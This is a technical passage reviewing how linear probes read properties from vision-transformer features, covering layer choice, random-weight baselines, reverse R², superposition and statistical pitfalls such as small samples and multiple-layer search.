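The University of Toronto paper *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* used pictures in which each object appears in many artistic styles and each style is applied to many objects. The researchers found each picture's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity between CLS tokens from frozen encoders. In the late layers of all five encoders tested, including CLIP, DINOv3 and MAE, the neighbour shared the picture's style less than 1% of the time.

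A trained linear map then reduced the token's 768 numbers to 256 and brought pictures of the same style together. With this map, the nearest neighbour had the right style about 88% of the time. In late layers, differences between objects seem to dominate cosine similarity, and the trained map can discount them. A second linear map, trained on object identity, also worked on the same token, so the token carries both style and object information.

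The separation was incomplete. As the style map grew larger or took its input from a deeper layer, more of its wrong neighbours showed the same class of object as the original picture. The researchers made the pictures with a style-transfer network, and their sample styles are single works such as *The Starry Night*. A linear map can therefore recover something like the palette and texture of a particular painting, but the 88% may not carry over to recognising an artistic movement.

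### Why the last layer is often not the best place to read

The clearest evidence on layer depth comes from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PEcore, the image–text encoder that came first on ImageNet and last on depth estimation in the earlier comparison with DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Bolya and colleagues froze the largest version, which has 50 layers, and tested each layer separately. They did the same with other encoders. The table gives the best layer's score, with the layer number in brackets, followed by the last layer's score.

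| Encoder | Layers | Tracking (higher is better) | Segmentation (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 50 | 56.8 (32); last 42.8 | 41.5 (44); last 38.6 | 0.249 (39); last 0.309 |
| SigLIP 2 | 40 | 43.5 (32); last 38.8 | 42.1 (34); last 41.3 | 0.302 (34); last 0.324 |
| AIMv2 | 24 | 54.7 (13); last 29.3 | 41.6 (20); last 31.9 | 0.311 (16); last 0.326 |
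| DINOv2 | 40 | 58.5 (40); last 58.5 | 48.7 (37); last 48.4 | 0.279 (27); last 0.290 |

Tracking follows an object through a video by matching patch features from frame to frame, with no training. Segmentation uses a linear probe, and depth uses a decoder from the same family as the one El Banani and colleagues used. The tracking score of AIMv2, which is trained to predict image patches and captions, falls by almost half between layer 13 and the last layer, while DINOv2's does not fall.

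Bolya and colleagues traced PEcore's tracking peak to a change in its attention. Up to layer 32, each patch token attends mostly to nearby patches. From layer 33, every token also attends to a few background tokens, which seem to collect information about the whole image. Tracking compares patch features directly, so it gets worse once the features stop being local. A depth decoder can use the extra information, which fits the later peak for depth at layer 39. By the last layer, the features still mark the main objects but have lost much of their spatial order.

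PEcore is trained to produce a single summary vector that matches the caption, and Bolya and colleagues argue that its late layers act as a decoder for that vector. Their experiment on a smaller model supports this. They made a series of changes to a standard image–text training recipe and measured object detection from frozen features after each one. The best layer's score rose by almost 10 points in total, but the last layer's score stopped improving after the first change. Two changes that mainly helped the model fit its training objective, a larger batch and a different optimiser, did not improve the best layer.

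Further training can move the spatial information to the last layer. Bolya and colleagues trained PEcore's last layer to reproduce the model's own layer 41 and to copy which patches SAM groups together. The last layer then scored 61.5 on tracking and 48.9 on segmentation, with a depth error of 0.275. A last layer can evidently hold good spatial features, so PEcore's output lacks them because of its training objective, not its architecture.

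The pattern is weaker in DINOv3. Its classification and segmentation scores rise smoothly to the last layer, while depth, tracking and point matching peak around layer 32 of 40. The researchers describe the gain over the last layer as slight and recommend using the last layer by default. The best layer can also differ between two classification tasks on the same encoder. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) introduces a method that selects layers for each task. In a 12-layer CLIP, it selected layers 4 to 6 for telling car models apart and layers 8 to 10 for bird species, whereas in MAE it selected the final layers.

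Odonnat and colleagues also probed eight places within each transformer layer, which computes several intermediate results before its output. Across 270 model-dataset pairs, the middle of the small network that follows the attention step was the best place to probe 64.8% of the time. The layer's output, the usual place, was best 5.9% of the time. For four encoders with about 300 million parameters each, probing the best place in the best layer beat probing the last layer's output by 1.7 to 4.4 points on average.

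These figures are upper bounds, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best place using test accuracy. The middle of that network is also usually wider than the layer's output, which gives the probe more numbers to work with and could explain some of its advantage. They also averaged the patch tokens and left out the CLS token, which may put the last layer of some models at a disadvantage. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that in a vision transformer trained to classify from its CLS token, probes on averaged tokens keep pace with probes on the CLS token until the last several layers and then stop improving.

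The choice of layer matters most when the test images differ from the training images. For the larger DINOv2 model in the study, choosing the best place to probe added 8.4 points to a score of 59.6% on quick hand-drawn doodles, but only 0.1 points to a score of 99.6% on photographs of flowers. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption grew more severe.

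### Which training makes which properties easier to read?

The scores below are reported in *DINOv3* and are for each encoder's last layer. Segmentation and ObjectNet use linear probes. Point matching and artwork retrieval (finding other photographs of the same museum piece) use only similarity between features.

| Encoder | Training | ObjectNet | Segmentation | Point matching | Artwork retrieval |
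|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | Images and text | 80.2 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 10.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 78.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 13.9 |
| Web-DINO | Images alone | 69.7 | 42.7 | 55.0 | 35.2 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 66.4 | 49.5 | 60.1 | 44.6 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.0 | 55.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 |

Image–text encoders do well at identifying categories but poorly at locating objects and telling individual objects apart. This is roughly what we would expect, because a caption usually names the objects in a picture without saying exactly where their edges are. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports a visible sign of this weakness in SigLIP 2, whose patch features turn into blocky noise away from the main objects. Image–text training also has strengths. When Bolya and colleagues connected frozen models to a language model and asked questions about scanned documents,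 PEcore scored 65.4% and DINOv2 only 14.7%.

Training on images alone does not guarantee good spatial features. Web-DINO has seven billion parameters, like DINOv3, but only matches SigLIP 2 on segmentation. In a more controlled comparison, the DINOv3 paper shows that spatial properties can become easier to read out without any gain in classification accuracy. An objective added late in training keeps the similarities between patch tokens close to those in an earlier copy of the model. It raised segmentation from 50.3 to 55.7 and reduced depth error from 0.307 to 0.281, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.0%.

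Together, the results of *DINOv3* and Bolya and colleagues for the same two encoders show that the gap in depth between the two kinds of training depends heavily on the readout.

| Readout of indoor depth | DINOv2 error | PEcore error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.372 | 0.590 |
| Larger decoder, last layer | 0.290 | 0.309 |
| Larger decoder, best layer | 0.279 | 0.249 |

PEcore looks far worse with a linear probe on the last layer. The difference almost disappears with a larger decoder, and PEcore does better when the layer can be chosen freely. The two groups' procedures differ in other details, but those alone can't explain such a large change.

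El Banani and colleagues' conclusion that image–text encoders fail to encode depth now looks too strong. They measured a depth error of 0.94 metres for the large version of CLIP, while Bolya and colleagues measured 0.40 from its last layer and 0.37 from layer 19 of 24. Neither paper explains the difference, which is specific to CLIP, since the two groups agree almost exactly on the large DINOv2, at 0.309 and 0.308. El Banani and colleagues also found that architecture matters, since a convolutional CLIP had an error of 0.53 and a vision transformer 0.94 after the same kind of training on the same image–text collection.

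Encoders trained on class labels are harder to rank. DeiT III ranked second on depth in El Banani and colleagues' comparison but below MAE on surface orientation. No current encoder is best at everything, and *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) reports that a single encoder usually excels at only one or two kinds of task.

### The claim at face value

Taken at face value, these results suggest that by some intermediate layer, a well-trained image model represents what objects are in the picture, how far away the visible surfaces are and which way they face. A small readout can recover this information, even when the model wasn't trained to predict distances or orientations. They also suggest that later layers reshape the information to suit the training objective, and at least one image generator appears to use it to produce its output.

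## Does high probe accuracy show that the model represents the property?

High probe accuracy alone doesn't show that the model represents the property. A linear probe can predict some properties accurately from an untrained network, so high accuracy doesn't show that the model learned anything about the property in training. Nor does it show how much of the variation in the features comes from the property. A probe for depth could score equally well whether depth accounts for most of that variation or very little of it. Low accuracy doesn't show that the property is absent either, because features can store a property linearly in a way that no linear probe can read.

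### What an untrained network gives a probe

The earlier pedestrian example shows how an untrained network can pass. No weighted sum of the pedestrian's side of the street, s, and facing direction, d, can tell whether the pedestrian faces the road. Now pass s and d through three units with arbitrary weights, each of which outputs zero instead of a negative number:

h₁ = max(0, 2s + d), h₂ = max(0, −s + 2d), h₃ = max(0, −s − 2d).

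| s | d | Faces the road? | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | (4h₁ + 3h₂ + 5h₃)/3 − 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | No | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | Yes | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 0 | 0 | 3 | +1 |

The last column is a weighted sum of the three units plus a constant, and it is −1 exactly when the pedestrian faces the road. The units' own weights are unrelated to streets. Some choices of three units would fail, but with many random units, almost every draw works. The table covers every possible case, so this isn't overfitting.

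Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a general version, which builds on older work on random features. Suppose we can write each property z_j of an image x as an average over an endless supply of random features ψ, each multiplied by its own coefficient β_j:

z_j(x) = E[β_j ψ(x)].

A random network with d features holds a sample from that supply. A probe can multiply each sampled feature by its coefficient and average the results, much as an opinion poll estimates the view of a population. Its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For k properties, a linear probe with a total squared error of at most ε exists with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

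d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ).

K is the maximum size of a feature. R limits the typical size of the coefficients and is larger for properties that depend sharply on small changes in the picture. For two properties, with K = R = 1 and ε = δ = 0.1, the guarantee needs 200 random features. If R is 10, it needs 20,000, far more than the 768 features in the CLS token of ViT-Base.

Kutluozen and colleagues drew cartoon faces and used them to probe DINOv3, once with trained weights and once with random weights. Probes on the random model predicted the face's position and size as well as probes on the trained model did, with R² above 0.85. For the shape and spacing of the eyes and mouth, R² was at most 0.23 with random weights and between 0.67 and 0.99 with trained weights.

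*From Edges to Depth* reports an average depth error of 0.875 metres on a trained vision transformer and about 1.07 metres on the random-weights baseline. The random model can use a patch's position to predict its depth, since the bottom of an indoor picture usually shows the nearby floor. Some studies now run this baseline for every model they test, including *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), which tested whether encoders use shape to tell objects from backgrounds. The same issue arises in neuroscience, where *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained vision networks predicted activity in macaque visual cortex with a correlation of 0.162, compared with 0.355 for trained ones.

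### Measuring the property's share of the features

A model can beat its random copy and still devote very little of its features to the property. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, the linear world model. Let z list the known factors behind an image, such as the positions of the objects in it, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The features h form a linear world model of z if

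h = Az + μ + e,

where A is a matrix, μ is a constant and e is a remainder uncorrelated with z. The remainder must also be small: the average of ‖e‖² can be at most σ²‖A‖², for some small σ². Here ‖A‖² is the total variance that the factors contribute to the features. An accurate linear probe requires only that some weighted sum of h comes close to z. A linear world model also requires the factors to account for most of what varies in h.

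To test this, Kutluozen and colleagues turn the probe around and predict the features from the factors. Because e is uncorrelated with z, the best linear prediction of h is Az + μ, and its error is e. The share of the features' variance that the factors explain is therefore

reverse R² = ‖A‖² / (‖A‖² + average of ‖e‖²),

which is at least 1/(1 + σ²) in a linear world model. Suppose a model has 100 features of equal variance. Two of them are exactly the two factors of interest, and the other 98 are unrelated to them. An ordinary probe then scores a perfect forward R² of 1, but reverse R² is only 2/100.

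Reverse R² has a ceiling that depends on the model. A prediction from r independent factors can vary in only r directions, so it can't explain more variance than the features have in their r most variable directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the features' principal directions, from largest to smallest, the ceiling is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

Dividing reverse R² by C_r makes it easier to compare encoders whose variance is spread over different numbers of directions. Another measure, spectral concentration, rescales the r most variable directions to equal variance and averages the fraction of each that the factors explain. A high value means the factors line up with the main directions of the features. Kutluozen and colleagues also train a probe on pictures in one drawing style and test it on pictures with the same layout in another style. A low score on these measures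 is evidence against a linear world model, but high scores don't prove that there is one.

The first test of the measures used a simulation with two known factors. The simulation passed the factors through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a two-layer network. With random weights, the network's forward R² was close to 1 once it had about 100 features. The table gives results for 1,024 features.

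| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to report the factors, large weights penalised | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained to report the factors, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 |

Reverse R² clearly separates these networks, which an ordinary probe can't distinguish. The penalty probably matters because reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights. Penalising those weights pushes the network to give the factors more variance.

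Kutluozen and colleagues expected reverse R² for random weights to fall towards zero as the network grew. It levelled off near 0.2, which they attribute to the network's finite width. A simpler explanation may be that the factors already explain 24.5% of the variance of the 256 cosines, and widening a random network adds directions without much changing the proportions.

### How pretrained encoders score

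To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, undersea and Wild West. Each scene has four people and two animals, whose positions give 12 factors. They probed the CLS token of the base-sized DINOv3 using ridge regression with a fixed penalty. Forward R² was 0.88 with trained weights and 0.33 with random weights.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit of training. Random features have 14 to 29 times less variance than trained ones, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and the fixed penalty limits those weights. When the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each model, the random model's score doubled to 0.66 and the trained model's rose to 0.91, so the gap shrank from 0.55 to 0.25.

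Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for random weights. In the undersea scenes, the factors accounted for 35% of the ceiling after training and 5% before it. Training also concentrated the variance that the factors could predict, with 17 principal directions holding 90% of it in the trained model, compared with 55 to 59 in copies with random weights. Training therefore gives object positions a much larger share of the features, but that share is still far from dominant.

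The table gives results with tuned penalties, averaged over the two styles. Each cell shows the trained model first and its random copy second. The final column is the correlation between predicted and true positions when a probe trained on one style is tested on the other.

| Features | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Cross-style correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
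| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.46 |
| Raw pixels, 32 × 32 | 0.995 | 0.166 | 0.42 | not reported |

The positions can be decoded slightly better from larger DINOv3 models, but they account for a smaller share of the variance, perhaps because larger models represent more of everything else.

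The last two rows deserve more attention than the paper gives them. A linear probe on a shrunken copy of the picture beats every encoder, so a high forward score on these scenes is weak evidence that an encoder has computed where things are. The pixels also come close to DINOv3 on reverse R² and beat all three DINOv3 sizes on the share of the ceiling. A random transformer may lose much of the structure already present in the pixels, and training may partly preserve it, so DINOv3's tenfold advantage over random weights doesn't mean that it created this structure. In ResNet-50, random weights even give better position decoding than trained weights, although Kutluozen and colleagues leave that model out of their counts because its random copy has uncalibrated normalisation layers.

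Transfer between styles gives better evidence for DINOv3. Using the average of the patch tokens and the fixed penalty, the correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. With random weights it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the trained model's lead stayed at about 0.4. But correlation doesn't measure errors of scale. Even after the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the new pictures, a probe on the CLS token reached an R² of only 0.16 for transfer in one direction and 0.31 in the other. CLIP with random weights also transferred almost as well as trained CLIP, so training doesn't help every encoder on this test.

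Results on three standard benchmarks were mixed. dSprites contains simple flat shapes, 3D Shapes shows one object in a plain room, and the version of MPI3D used here contains realistic renderings of an object on a robot arm. Each cell again lists trained models first.

| Benchmark | Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3, base | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
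| dSprites | CLIP, base | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3, base | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| MPI3D | CLIP, base | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3, base | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP, base | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |

On 3D Shapes, an encoder with random weights scores the same as a trained one on the forward probe and much higher on reverse R². Kutluozen and colleagues explain that when only a few properties vary across images, those properties account for much of the variation in the pixels. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes have a reverse R² of 0.84, so a random encoder whose output stays close to its input can score highly without learning anything.

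The results also depend on how researchers code the factors. Coding an angle as a single number instead of a sine and a cosine moved DINOv3's reverse R² on 3D Shapes from 0.559 below that of its random copy to 0.075 above it. For two of the six pairs in the table, the difference between the trained encoder and its random copy changed sign under some coding. On celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, trained encoders reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and random copies 7% to 11%, which is closer to the results for the cartoon scenes.

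Kutluozen and colleagues accept that low scores rule out only a linear world model of the chosen factors. A model might represent a factor faithfully along a curve, or in a direction with little variance, and still score badly. They don't expect a general-purpose encoder to meet the strict definition, because it is useful for such an encoder to represent much more than any short list of factors.

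### Does a represented property need much variance?

Experiments with small networks suggest that high probe accuracy doesn't show this. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to answer two unrelated questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, while the hard one explained about 5%.

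The researchers' measure is the same as reverse R² for a single factor. The hard answer would score no more than about a tenth of its ceiling, even though the network computes it perfectly and uses it for half of its task. The researchers also changed the activations along the direction for each answer. This flipped the network's output for that question without affecting its output for the other, and the hard answer needed a smaller change.

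Part of the difference comes from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard question first narrowed the gap but did not close it. In networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of objects, colour accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks, whereas shape accounted for the most in ResNets. A property's share of the variance therefore depends on details of training and architecture that have little to do with how much the network relies on it.

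Variance could still matter for robustness. If a property moves the features by only 0.1 units, a probe needs a weight of 10 to recover a property that varies by 1. A disturbance of 0.05 along that direction then shifts the probe's prediction by 0.5. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore expect probes that rely on low-variance directions to fail more often on unfamiliar images. Their comparison of encoders gives little support for this. Reverse R² is a third lower for the large DINOv3 than for the small one, but transfer to the other style is no worse. Among the trained encoders in the table, ResNet-50 has the highest reverse R² and the lowest cross-style correlation.

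Reverse R² is therefore a good test of whether a list of factors describes most of the variation in the features, but not of whether the model represents one property among many. For that weaker claim, it is more informative to compare the probe with the same kind of probe trained on raw pixels and on features from a model with random weights, and to check whether it still works when the images change. Even if the probe passes these checks, it may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property in the data, and the model may never use what the probe detects.

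### Properties that a linear probe can't reach

Probes can succeed too easily, but they can also fail on properties that the features store linearly. Interpreting probes often involves the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. The phrase has quickly become common. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

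Lee and colleagues describe several versions of the hypothesis that networks represent properties as directions. The strong version, that networks represent every property this way, has known counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one analysis of DINOv2 found that closeness to central points describes its features for handwritten digits better than directions do. The weak version, that networks represent some properties as directions, is almost impossible to refute. Under a causal version, moving the activations along the direction should also change the property. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is testable only when researchers specify the model, the layer, the definition of the property and the dataset.

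Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two ideas that the linear representation hypothesis tends to merge. Linear representation means the feature vector h is a weighted sum of directions, h = Az, with one direction per property. Linear accessibility means a linear probe can recover each property from h. Linear representation doesn't imply linear accessibility when a model stores more properties than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

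Suppose a model stores three properties in two numbers, using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each property has a strength between 0 and 1, and at most two are present at once. A probe has to decide whether the first property's strength is above 0.5.

| Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Features | Property 1 above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | (0.1, 0.87) | Yes |
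| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | (0.1, −0.87) | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | (0.6, 0) | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | (0.4, 0) | No |

The features are exactly linear in the properties, but the point for "no" lies inside the triangle formed by the three points for "yes", so no linear probe can separate them. The three directions add up to zero, so the only way to change the strengths without changing the features is to raise or lower all three by the same amount. At least one property is always absent, so a nonlinear readout that uses this fact can still recover the strengths exactly.

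Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a model needs to store m properties when at most k are present at once. A nonlinear readout can recover them from about k log(m/k) dimensions. Linear probes with a fixed error limit need at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k), and k² log m dimensions are enough. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers into the first two formulas, ignoring unknown constants. For a million properties with 100 present at a time, a nonlinear readout needs about 920 dimensions and linear probes need about 20,000. The gap is much smaller when fewer properties are present together. With ten at a time, the formulas give about 115 and 500, so linear probes might work on a patch token of 768 numbers.

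Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes on artificial features built in this way. They left some combinations of properties out of training and tested only on those. With up to 500 properties, a linear probe got 83% of the new cases right. Sparse coding, which searches for the smallest set of properties that would explain each feature vector, got 92%. When the researchers gave it the true direction of every property, it reached about 97% even with 10,000 properties. But it fell behind the linear probe at the larger sizes when it had to learn the directions itself, so it isn't yet a dependable replacement.

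On activations from real language models, the two methods performed nearly equally. For Gemma-2-2B, the linear probe averaged 95.6% across eight text-classification tasks, and sparse coding averaged 95.8%. Those tasks did not hold out any combinations, so they can't show whether the failure in the artificial data also occurs in practice. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not test image encoders. Superposition may explain why a probe fails on an image model, but there is little direct evidence so far about how often it does.

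### Why linear readouts work at all

Since a deep network could arrange information in countless nonlinear ways, the success of linear probes needs an explanation. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a result for networks trained to predict class labels. They assume that the labels depend on underlying factors z through softmax(W\*z), where W\* is a fixed matrix, and that the network ends in a linear layer U. If the last features have at least as many dimensions as W\* has independent directions, every network that minimises the training loss satisfies

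h = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\* and Uν(z) = 0.

To get every class probability right, the network's scores Uh must match W\*z, apart from a constant added to all of them. The part of the features that affects Uh must therefore be linear in z. The other part, ν(z), doesn't affect the loss, so it can be anything. This means a linear probe can be perfectly accurate even when ν(z) accounts for most of the features' variance, which reverse R² detects. When the features have too few dimensions, the best ones are usually nonlinear. In simulations with eight relevant directions, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones when the features had fewer than eight dimensions, and both were almost perfect with eight or more.

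Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, make a related argument about language models. Parts of a transformer, including the output layer, apply linear maps to the activations, and a property that passes through such a map must lie in a fixed set of directions. Their proof assumes that the map can already decode the property, so it explains the property's form but not why the property is there. In a more informative experiment, they trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In some runs the network was still about 95% accurate on new problems, but a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20% accurate.

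Both arguments are strongest for the layer just before a linear output. They apply much less to the middle layers of an image encoder, or to an encoder like DINOv3, whose training doesn't use class labels.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) assume that linear readouts trained on some combinations of factors, such as certain shapes in certain colours, work on all other combinations, and that training on a different valid selection gives the same predictions. For factors with two values each, they prove that the features must then be a sum of one vector per factor, and that changing one factor must move the features at right angles to the direction in which changing any other does.

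Uselis and colleagues then checked how closely CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models fit this description. They kept only the directions that the probes use and scaled them to equal variance, so unrelated material couldn't lower the score as it does with reverse R². The sum of separate vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variation in trained models and 12% to 42% in a random baseline. The directions of change for different factors were also closer to perpendicular after training, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 instead of 0.32. Probes were more accurate on combinations missing from their training data when the encoder fit the description better. This is only a correlation, and much of the variation doesn't fit the sum, but it links linear structure to generalization, which a probe's accuracy on familiar combinations can't show.

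## Could the probe be picking up something else?

A probe can beat the random-weights baseline because of something other than the property. With few images, it can fit meaningless labels, and if researchers try many layers, the best one can score well by chance. A probe can also memorise an answer for each kind of object, or rely on a cue that happens to accompany the property. Researchers can address each of these errors, usually by changing how they choose and split the images.

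### Small samples

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways a linear boundary can split a set of points into two classes. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short derivation. Let C(p, N) be the number of ways a boundary through the origin can split p points in N dimensions. The points must be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent.

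Now add one point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so this happens for C(p, N − 1) labellings. Therefore

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1).

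Applying this repeatedly gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

When p is no larger than N, this equals 2ᵖ, the number of possible labellings. A probe's constant term acts as one extra dimension, so a probe on 768 features has N = 769 and can separate any labelling of up to 769 images. With two features, N is 3, and by the formula a probe can separate 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. For the four pedestrian cases described earlier, the two it can't separate are "faces the road" and its opposite.

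Collecting a few more than 769 images doesn't help much, because with 768 features a linear boundary can still separate over 99.9% of the possible labellings of 1,400 images. That share falls to exactly half at 1,538 images and to below 0.01% at 1,700.

Perfect accuracy on a small training set is not evidence that an encoder represents the property being probed. In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) had only 37 photographs of emeralds. A gemologist had graded 21 as clean to the naked eye, nine as moderately flawed and seven as heavily flawed. They probed four frozen encoders, each of which produced 768 features per image. They trained each probe on 36 images, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every image.

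With so few images, infinitely many boundaries fit the training grades. Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, narrows the choice and often improves predictions for new images, but it can't show whether there was a real pattern to find.

To check whether the probe's score could be due to chance, Hackett and colleagues used a label-permutation test. They shuffled the grades among the images and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of these runs that scored at least as well as the real data. Their score, the AUC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random image of a given grade above a random image of another grade, and guessing gives 0.5. The table compares logistic regression, a linear probe, with XGBoost, a nonlinear method that combines many decision trees.

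| Features | Logistic AUC | p-value | XGBoost AUC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on class labels | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.604 | 0.121 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.735 | 0.011 | 0.706 | 0.021 |
| MAE | 0.636 | 0.053 | 0.713 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3 | 0.625 | 0.079 | 0.470 | 0.439 |
| Random numbers | 0.474 | not reported | 0.689 | not reported |

XGBoost scored 0.689 on random numbers, higher than it did on two real encoders, so its 0.713 on MAE is weak evidence of nonlinear information about the flaws. Plain accuracy would have been even more misleading, because the logistic probe got 56.8% right on random numbers, the same as always answering "clean", and 48.6% on SigLIP 2.

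Hackett and colleagues also ran a second linear method, bringing the total to eight linear tests of real encoders. To correct cautiously for multiple tests, we can multiply each p-value by eight. The corrected values are 0.024 for the encoder trained on class labels and 0.088 for SigLIP 2, so only the first result is convincing on its own.

Even a small p-value shows only that the features are related to the grade, and that relation could come from something other than the flaws. When the researchers edited dark deposits into the 21 clean stones, the probe's grade changed for eight stones with SigLIP 2 and for four with the encoder trained on class labels. The edits may have been too mild for some stones, or the probes may partly rely on something else, such as colour.

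### Searching many layers and positions

Suppose a probe answers a yes-or-no question about 200 test images, half of them "yes", using features that contain no relevant information. Its accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Now suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 300 positions, for example 25 image regions in each of 12 layers, and reports the best accuracy.

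If the results are independent and a single probe reaches some score with probability q, at least one of the 300 reaches it with probability

1 − (1 − q)³⁰⁰.

The probability of scoring at least 60% by luck is about 0.0028 at a single position, but the probability that at least one of 300 positions does so is 57%. The best of the 300 scores averages about 60% from luck alone, ten points above chance level. To keep the risk of a false discovery below 5%, the researcher should require a score of 63%, instead of the 56.5% that would be enough for a single position. If the researcher searched every token in every layer of ViT-Base, a total of 2,364 positions, the best score would average about 62% by luck.

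Choosing the position on the validation images and scoring only that position on the test images removes this bias. A high validation score that was due to chance doesn't carry over to the test images, so without a real signal the chosen position's test accuracy averages 50%.

Neighbouring layers usually hold similar features, so their scores are not independent and the inflation is smaller than this calculation suggests. A permutation test can measure it if every shuffled run repeats the whole search. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does this for 29 layers of a language model, with

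p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of shuffles and k is the number whose best layer matched or beat the real result. None of its 200 shuffles did, so p = 1/201. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) adds that each shuffle must assign the same labels at every layer, because separate shuffles would destroy the correlation between layers.

The inflation varies widely. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched 1,024 attention heads, the separate units of a language model's attention steps, for heads where the distances between demographic groups matched differences in their survey answers. When Robbani shuffled the groups, the best head still reached correlations of about 0.34 to 0.46 in the luckiest 5% of runs. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head had a correlation of 0.45, which fell to between 0.21 and 0.32 when Robbani chose the head on one part of the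 data and scored it on another.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the same effect in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer by its test score raised the score by 0.034 on average, and by up to 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output but did worse than the output when they chose the layer using validation data. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, searched only 12 layers per model and found average inflation of 0.001 to 0.019.

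### Probes that learn the task themselves

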